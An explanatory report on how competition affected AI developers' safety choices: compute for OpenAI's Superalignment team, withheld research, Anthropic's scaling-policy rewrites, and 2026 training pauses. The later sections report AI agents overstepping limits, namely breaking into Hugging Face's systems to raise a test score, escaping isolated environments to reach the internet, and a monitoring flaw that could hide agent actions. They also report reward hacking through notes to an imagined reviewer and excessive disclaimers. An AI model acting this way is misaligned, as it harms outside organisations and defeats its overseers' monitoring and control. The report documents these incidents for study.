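This reply is partly fair, because the original announcement did mention many teams and four years had not passed. But those teams were supposed to be working on superintelligence alignment, which Sutskever and Leike had described as separate from OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI can count any safety work towards the 20%, work it was already doing before the announcement may make up much of the total. Kwon also didn't say how much compute the company had used so far, so nobody outside could check.

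### How far competition explains the shortage

Leike's remark about products suggests that competition for customers was a factor, and there is some evidence that customers were using up OpenAI's chips. In November 2023, Altman announced on X that OpenAI was pausing new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions because demand had exceeded capacity. Any compute that went to a long-term research project could have served paying users or trained the next model.

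Competition over capability is a less convincing explanation, because GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for most of the team's existence. OpenAI knew that Google and Anthropic were working on stronger models, but it could spare compute more easily then than it has been able to since.

Leike and OpenAI's leaders also disagreed about how to do safety research. When Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out an approach based on rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". They put much more weight on the models OpenAI was building than on theories about future ones. Leike said he had disagreed with the leadership about its "core priorities" for quite some time (Fortune, 2024). Managers who doubted the team's research agenda would have had a reason to refuse it compute even without competition.

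Competition therefore probably explains the shortage of chips better than it explains why this team went without them. OpenAI also made its promise without agreeing on how to measure it or reserving any chips, so the team had to argue for its share every quarter against groups whose work would bring in revenue much sooner, and after November 2023 it had to do so without its best advocate.

The commercial defence of those priorities came up in court in 2026. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without the kind of safety work those teams did, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. In cross-examination, a lawyer asked whether she understood that developing AI required massive amounts of compute, like that which OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft. Safety researchers need compute too, so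 a company that stopped competing might have less to give them. That argument justifies raising money, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would refuse safety researchers a share of the compute it bought.

OpenAI also lost staff because of this choice. A former researcher told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that by August 2024 nearly half of those who had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival, within weeks of resigning, and Schulman followed him there in August, three months after taking over the research on future risks. OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in late 2024 and later its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. A promise to a team is much harder to enforce once the team is closed, even if its work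 continues.

### The figures of 2026

Two developers have since given figures for the compute they devote to safety. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of statistics on its own research. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety, as did 12% of the compute used for research carried out by AI itself, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had moved 5 to 10% of its compute from training new models to safety. OpenAI also moved some staff to safety during its pauses in training that year.

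OpenAI now monitors its most capable models during reinforcement learning and testing that involve tools. This adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The figure resembles the one in the 2023 promise but measures something different.

| Figure | Percentage of what? | What does it count? |
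|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise, 2023: 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, to be spent over four years | Superintelligence alignment at first, all safety work in OpenAI's later account |
| Anthropic, 2026: about 6% | Compute used for AI research in one week | Work that served safety more than capability |
| Anthropic, 2026: about 12% | The part of that compute used for research by AI itself | The same |
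| Chen, 2026: 5 to 10% | OpenAI's compute | An increase, from an unpublished starting share |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026: about 20% | Compute used by the monitored work | Watching models as they run |

These numbers measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Anthropic's percentage excludes the chips that serve customers. If those took 45% of its compute, as in Gan's model, its 6% would be 3.3% of the total. Chen's figure is the change in OpenAI's safety share, which could have gone from 1% to 6% or from 10% to 20%.

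The companies also have no shared definition of safety work. Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, so its 6% is a conservative figure. If another 10% of its research compute served both purposes equally, a less cautious company could report 16% for the same research. A lot of work is hard to classify. For example, the Superalignment team's main goal was to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, and a model that could do that research would probably also be good at making models more capable.

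Journalists have described Anthropic's 6% and 12% figures differently. Soni described them as safety work, while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described them as "safety monitoring", which sounds more like OpenAI's 20%.

Compute is an incomplete measure because some safety research needs skilled people more than chips. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic made this point and acknowledged that developers have no standard method of measurement. A single week may also be unusual, since a large training run starting the next week could lower the share without anyone cutting safety research.

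Anthropic wrote that it would expect its measurements to change if developers coordinated on pace. It didn't say by how much or in which direction, but the statement suggests that its allocation depends partly on what rivals are doing. The company also gave more ordinary reasons in its prospectus, where it called safety work "resource-intensive", described the returns as unclear and told investors that it had to divide limited funds between compute, staff and safety, Wang and Soni report. It did not disclose what it spends on safety research. Cost is hard to separate from competition, because the race is a large part of why chips and staff are so expensive.

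Chen's figure also casts some doubt on scarcity as an explanation for what happened in 2023. OpenAI later shifted a noticeable share of its compute to safety in a year when its rivals were at most a few months behind. It had far more chips by then, and its models had just broken into another company's systems, which gave managers stronger reasons to act. Still, OpenAI made this shift during a close race, after failing to give the Superalignment team its share when it had a comfortable lead.

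### From open papers to withheld methods

Research managers also decide which findings to publish. AI companies used to publish a great deal. In 2017 Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI disclosed that the model had 175 billion parameters and listed the main sources of its training data.

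OpenAI stopped doing this with GPT-4. In its March 2023 technical report, it described the model's test results and some of its risks but withheld its size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that he expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful.

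Some rivals did the same. When Google introduced PaLM 2 two months later, it also withheld the model's size and design details. Meta, by contrast, released Llama 2 in July with downloadable parameters and a long paper on how it had trained them. Competition could explain both choices. OpenAI and Google had methods that others wanted to copy. Meta was behind and earned its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving a model away and could gain if outside programmers improved it.

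In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some said the company was reluctant to release results that rivals could use or that made its Gemini models look bad. One said managers had stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it routinely published them after warning those affected.

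In 2026, leading American developers still keep most of their training methods private, which is one reason Epoch AI has to label its estimates of training compute speculative. But they have begun to publish more about how their models behave and how the companies themselves use them. Along with its compute figures, Anthropic released data on how much of its research AI performs and how often its monitoring system blocks an AI agent's actions. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic promised a yearly account of its progress towards its charter. According to Soni, OpenAI said in September that it would regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and began with six cases.

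These disclosures are voluntary, and each company chooses what to measure. Outsiders still can't tell what a developer has left out.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

A developer that publishes a new training method may lose its advantage within months. If everyone can copy a discovery, each company also has less reason to fund the next one. Some findings are dangerous in themselves, such as a detailed account of how to remove a model's safeguards, which could help criminals before anyone has fixed the problem. A developer may also keep a method private out of caution about the race, because publishing it speeds up every competitor, including those that spend little on safety.

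These are better arguments for withholding methods than for withholding safety findings. If one company discovers that a common training technique teaches models to deceive their users, its rivals may be using the same technique. Keeping the discovery private leaves the rivals' customers, and perhaps other people, at risk. Outside researchers can't check a result they haven't seen, and each company may have to make the same mistake to learn from it. In 2023 the Superalignment team recognised this and planned to share its results broadly, describing the safety of other companies' models as an important part of its work.

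Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made a similar case after OpenAI's models broke into his company's systems in July 2026. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, he argued that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. His company's business depends on openly shared models, so he had a commercial interest in making this argument. But the incident partly supports him, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack first and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause the following week.

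Secrecy can also lead a company to assume that a rival has a stronger model in-house and hurry to catch up. Openness could calm that fear or confirm it, and in the race models its effect depends on whether companies can respond to each other. In Gan's model, immediately publishing all capability findings removes the contest, but no real developer is likely to go that far.

A developer could publish how much compute it uses, how capable its unreleased models are and what has gone wrong with them, and still keep its training methods private. But some safety findings reveal methods too. A short delay in publishing can give a company time to repair a flaw, but a six-month embargo on a finding about models that rivals already sell is harder to defend on safety grounds.

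The evidence that competition influenced developers' decisions to keep findings private is stronger than the evidence that it affected the Superalignment team's compute. OpenAI gave competition as a reason in writing on the day it released GPT-4, and one of its founders said it was a bigger reason than safety. Cost is a poor explanation, since writing a paper is cheap compared with training a model. Fear of misuse explains some of the silence about methods, but a model's parameter count is of little use to a criminal and could help a rival build a similar model. The evidence about Google DeepMind is weaker because it comes mostly from unnamed staff. If their account is right, the company held back papers to protect its products' reputation as well as its methods. Customers and regulators would most need to read the papers that could damage that reputation.

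## Training: Anthropic's promise to pause and why it was withdrawn

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what those models could do. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early *safety framework* (a developer's published policy on the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability). In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with narrower ones that depend on what its rivals are doing.

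### How the promise worked

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would reach ASL-3 and need stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

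To keep this promise, Anthropic had to know that a model was nearing a dangerous capability before the model reached it. It planned to test its models each time their "effective compute", which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the training method, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give warning while a model's effective compute would still have to grow sixfold to reach the danger level. A model that passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level.

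The original 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

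*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published with the 2026 rewrite, is by an Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the change. The employee points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones, but concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that this was Anthropic's fault. In the comments, readers argued over an earlier description of such commitments, which promised delay "if needed" and did not mention rivals. One thought it would be odd to read that as a promise to delay only if others did. But the same description warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

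### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

The policy became more flexible well before 2026. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. It also dropped the fixed sixfold buffer, since nobody could measure so precisely how far a model was from a danger level. In its notes on the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits that under the old rules it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

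In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew a promise to define each safety level, and the tests for it, before building a model at the level below. The change attracted attention in May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not defined ASL-4 in the detail it had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Those thresholds lacked the detailed warning tests it had originally promised.

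About a week before that release, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. Anthropic justified the change by saying that large numbers of people were more likely to misuse a model by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it, and that few employees could carry out such a theft.

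None of these changes is good evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic gave technical reasons for each, and some are convincing. It also gave Opus 4 the stronger protections before establishing that the model needed them, so the policy was still affecting its decisions. But the company could change a requirement days before it first applied, and it faced no penalty for breaking the policy beyond damage to its reputation.

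### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which withdrew the promise to pause, took effect on 24 February. Anthropic wrote that the change was "driven by a collective action problem", the kind of problem Askell and colleagues had described in 2019. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

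A pause was becoming more plausible at the time. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its next threshold for automating AI research, but said this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Competition was also close, since OpenAI had released a similarly capable model on the same day as Opus 4.6.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. That level should stop most attacks by the best state hackers. In its own plan, Anthropic promises ambitious research on security but does not guarantee that it will reach that level.

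The best defence of the change is that, if one company can't afford that level of security, a promise to pause until it gets there could amount to a promise to stop developing frontier models. Anthropic may have thought it better to withdraw such a promise openly than to break it later.

### When Anthropic must still delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, keeps the commitments about competitors from version 3.0. They cover three situations:

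- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and must delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
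- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match it. It does not necessarily have to delay.

Nothing in this list obliges Anthropic to delay if it has no significant lead and even one close competitor is careless, although the 2023 promise seemed to cover that case. Anthropic also has no duty to delay if it can't tell how close or how careful its competitors are, because the first two duties apply only when it has good evidence. Developers keep a lot of their work secret, so such uncertainty may be common.

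Anthropic doesn't say how many months make a lead significant, which matters when the leading American companies are so close together. Suppose Anthropic were three months ahead and considered any lead over one month significant. If its rivals kept up their pace, its duty to delay would end after about two months, whether or not it had fixed the problem.

The threshold for a "highly capable" model is also high. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold can instead be met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

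Anthropic compares this with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The second comparison could matter soon, because in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. If other causes were slowing progress at the same time, even a full doubling from AI's help would not be enough.

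Even when no duty to delay applies, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and state whether it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high but goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs and describe its efforts to get governments to act. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Outside experts must review reports on highly capable models if the public version leaves out important information, but they can only comment.

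Anthropic also remains free to pause, as it clarified in April 2026. The July version says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the list does not cover. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has since postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Apparently no clause required the delay. A voluntary pause can make a model as safe as a compulsory one, but rivals can rely on it less when deciding whether to hold back themselves.

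### The clauses in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

By April 2025, OpenAI had also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not rise, The Decoder reported at the time. In its first framework, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this limit with a system in which a more dangerous model could be released if it had strong enough safeguards. Experts were split, with some praising the clearer risk categories.

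OpenAI's other conditions were that it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim to be more protective. Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its framework. It described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

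| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What permits weaker safeguards? | No significant lead and at least one careless close rival, or too little evidence to tell | A confirmed rival model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards | Other developers not adopting similar protections |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and responsible officer, plus board and Trust if rivals' risks play a major role | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |
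| What is the limit? | Existing protections against weapons misuse must stay, but no guaranteed level for the most advanced models | No meaningful rise in overall risk, and safeguards stronger than the rival's | No specific minimum |
| What must it disclose? | A comparison with rivals in the Risk Report | The adjustment, and evidence that it is still more protective | No specific announcement |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest as written, because OpenAI must first show that a rival has done something dangerous. Anthropic requires more approval from people outside management. Google DeepMind kept the most discretion.

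In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. It had just concluded that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the rewrite doesn't seem to have been a response to Anthropic's change. OpenAI confirmed that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 framework.

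### When one company's pause makes the world less safe

Anthropic argues that pausing alone might achieve little and might do harm. The second claim is harder to establish, and whether it is true depends on the danger.

For harms that grow with use, the main question is where customers go. Let *r* be the risk from each unit of use of the careful company's model and *R* the risk from the same use of a rival's. If a fraction *m* of the careful company's customers switch during the pause and the rest stop using AI, the total risk rises only if

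*m·R* > *r*

If the rival's model is twice as dangerous, the pause does harm only if more than half of the customers switch to it. A pause in training is less likely to cause that many to switch than a withdrawal from sale, because customers can keep using the current model. They might still leave for better models over a year or two.

The risk from biological weapons is different because an attacker can choose the least protected model. Once a rival sells a capable model with poor safeguards, Anthropic's restraint may do little to stop a determined attacker. That restraint still wouldn't increase the danger unless Anthropic's work was otherwise helping to prevent such attacks.

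The case for continuing is weakest when any developer could lose control of its own model. Suppose two developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If one stops and the other's risk stays the same, the total falls to 10%. Stopping would increase the total only if it raised the other developer's risk above 19%. That could happen if the company that stopped had been doing safety research that nearly halved its rival's risk, or if it had been about to use its influence to bring about strong regulation. In Gan's model, a near-halt by one of three developers lowers the total risk.

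Anthropic's warning is more convincing for a long pause, because the company could lose its income, staff and influence, but it is much less convincing for a pause of a few weeks to fix a known fault. A company that says a careless rival leaves it no choice should be able to name the rival and the missing safeguard. By its own account, Anthropic could not do so in February 2026 because that situation had not arisen.

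Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports making an exception to the promise better than it supports dropping it, and the promise already had an exception for careless rivals. Under the old policy, Anthropic would normally pause if safeguards were missing and needed a reason to continue, whereas the new policy normally lets it continue unless it finds that it is ahead or that all its close rivals are careful.

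Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against unregulated AI, rejects competition as an excuse. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he says AI companies created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years, when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. This charge applies less to Anthropic than to the industry as a whole, because Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without passing a federal one. But Anthropic still has to show that it is trying to solve the collective action problem it cites.

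### How standards can fall one step at a time

Each clause may look reasonable on its own, but it may lower standards when several companies have one. Suppose three developers have safeguards that score 9, 7 and 4 out of 10, and the third releases a dangerous model. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the first two could both drop to 5 and still be more protective than the third. The third then loses much of any speed advantage it had from weaker safeguards, so it cuts them to 3. The others can now drop to 4, which takes the most careful company from 9 to 4 while it remains more protective than the third.

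OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise should slow this down. But once a rival has released a dangerous model, any increase is measured from a higher level of risk, and small increases add up. Ten adjustments that each raise the risk by 1% raise it by 10.5% altogether. A company could avoid this by measuring every change against the risk on a fixed date, keeping minimum safeguards whatever its rivals do, and restoring the safeguards it had relaxed when the rival improves.

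Anthropic does promise a minimum level of protection against one kind of danger. Whatever its rivals do, it says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against people with basic technical training making chemical or biological weapons. It has also committed to matching competitors' better safeguards, which could raise standards. But that commitment only covers safeguards Anthropic could adopt at about the same cost as its competitor, and it need not delay anything to adopt them. Competition is most likely to make developers skip safeguards that take a lot of money or time.

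### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei gives a more hopeful account of how competition affects safety. He argues that Anthropic can reduce the risk from the whole industry through a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competitors copy it because they want the same staff, customers and public approval. This is different from building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

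Amodei's most concrete example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This spreads safety work through commercial self-interest, so rivals don't have to share Anthropic's values. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that rivals can also adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them.

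The spread of safety frameworks fits this account. OpenAI adopted its first one on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Like Anthropic's, it could limit development as well as deployment. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and that month 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of their own. By May 2026, less than three years after Anthropic adopted its voluntary policy, such frameworks had become close to a legal expectation, and OpenAI (2026) was publishing a separate document to explain how its practices fitted California's AI transparency law and a European code of practice.

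Other developers had reasons besides Anthropic's example to adopt safety policies. The British government had asked leading developers to publish theirs before its summit in November 2023, and OpenAI was already setting up a team to assess catastrophic risks. The companies' exceptions for careless rivals also appeared within months of each other, in October 2024, February 2025 and April 2025, so competitors may copy weak clauses as readily as strong ones.

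Amodei acknowledges that although a leading company has more influence over the others, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to do both. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". He also points to Amodei's admission that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could get some of the benefit without advancing the frontier.

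Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but worries that it may mislead. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them, and rivals may then copy it for the wrong reason. The evidence for the effect also comes from Amodei, who is describing his own company's success. The effect should be strongest for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily adopt, such as publishing a framework. It should be weaker for a promise to pause, because even if recruits praise the promise, a rival that copies it may have to give up months of progress.

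The main dispute is therefore over how much safety the industry gains from Anthropic being in front rather than just behind, which nobody has measured. The answer matters more under the new policy, because Anthropic's firmest duty to delay applies only when it has a significant lead. If its own progress spurs rivals to catch up, that duty will apply less often.

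## Training: the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their training twice in the second half of 2026. Three of the halts followed incidents in which AI models got onto the internet or into other organisations' computers without permission. Anthropic says no such incident caused the fourth, a delay in pretraining its next model.

| Halt | When | What stopped | Condition for restarting |
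|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first | Two weeks after the July incident, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | RL on new models meant for release | Stricter isolation, monitoring and evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic's first | Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August | RL on higher-risk tasks | A tool that blocks escape attempts, or a manual review |
| OpenAI's second | 20 September to 1 October | RL and internal use of frontier models | Repairs to flaws that OpenAI found by attacking its own defences |
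| Anthropic's second | November to January at the earliest | Pretraining of the next model | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety and security |

### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models worked as *agents*, meaning they pursued a goal over many steps using software tools. During the test, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were trying to get a higher score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR, which later reviewed the incident, reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

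OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI gave no exact dates for this halt, but according to Axios, Altman had said by 30 July that the incident had forced the company to pause training.

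A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. The company therefore kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it trained and tested on a smaller scale. OpenAI wrote that it restarted the run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It had traced the attack to its own models on 20 July, so the hold lasted less than six weeks.

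Much of OpenAI's work continued. The company told readers of its policy newsletter, "This is not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products." Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it. By then the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents. The halt may have freed some chips for this work.

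OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the investigation alone had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. That estimate excludes staff time and delayed training, which probably cost far more.

OpenAI set its own conditions for the restart and judged when it had met them, and no regulator or outside evaluator had to approve. But it gave its staff a clearer duty to stop future runs. If the new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who should then halt the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

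### OpenAI's second pause

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest tasks from the July test in a simulated environment, with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to get into those targets in 56% of the tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. But on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

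OpenAI contained the incident and halted reinforcement learning and its own use of frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in the software, escaped from isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its networks and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

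The company reported that its agents had not found a route to the internet that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. This assurance is limited because an agent might still use a difficult route, and monitors help only if someone stops the agent in time.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had found further weaknesses. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had since repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

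OpenAI seems to have become quicker to stop. In July its agents attacked another company. In September a model gained only limited internet access, but OpenAI halted both the training of frontier models and its own use of them. It was also under much more public scrutiny by then. The September incident suggests that OpenAI's conditions for restarting in August were too weak, or that it did not apply them everywhere. A company that writes its own conditions can make this mistake without pressure from rivals, but competition gives it a reason to accept less evidence before restarting.

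### Anthropic's halt and the earlier problems with its training

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. On 30 July it reported three, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests where an outside partner had mistakenly left the internet connected. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

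Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused outside cyberattack tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. For several weeks it also halted reinforcement learning (RL) on unreleased models in its higher-risk *environments*. An environment is a training task together with the tools the model may use and the program that scores it. Anthropic used the time to build a tool that recognises and blocks attempts to escape. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a newer version of the tool. Anthropic made these decisions itself and did not quantify the delay.

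Anthropic had also interrupted training earlier in the year without telling the public. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The model had started writing notes to an imagined reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier version of the model, which had not learned these habits, and changed the training environments.

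By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults and put those back only once they were fixed. Some faulty environments stayed in use too long because staff had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic does not blame competition for this backlog. But a competing company has an obvious reason to add training tasks faster than it can check them, and an experiment by Anthropic suggests that doing so can be dangerous. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its environment and attack other systems to get a better score. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several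 of Anthropic's public models. The experiment exaggerates the danger of ordinary training, which contains a much smaller proportion of faulty tasks, but it still suggests that time spent repairing environments makes the finished model safer.

That spring, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did this three months before it discovered its own incidents, so it was willing to accept some delay without a public failure to prompt it. But the effort largely missed outside tests, where the incidents happened.

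### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided it needed better alignment and better protection for the model's *weights* (its parameters). He wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", nor to a credible concern that one had happened. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

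Customers can still use Anthropic's existing models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic is also still doing research, subject to a separate 14-day waiting period before it uses new frontier models to improve later ones. But the delay takes some skilled people away from making models more capable. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

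Delaying a run before it starts has practical advantages. Anthropic has not yet committed chips to it, doesn't have to decide what to do with a half-trained model, and can improve the training data before the model learns from it. OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, began after its models had done something wrong, so OpenAI could point to the incidents when explaining the delays to staff and investors. A precautionary delay is harder to justify to them because they can't see the accident it may prevent.

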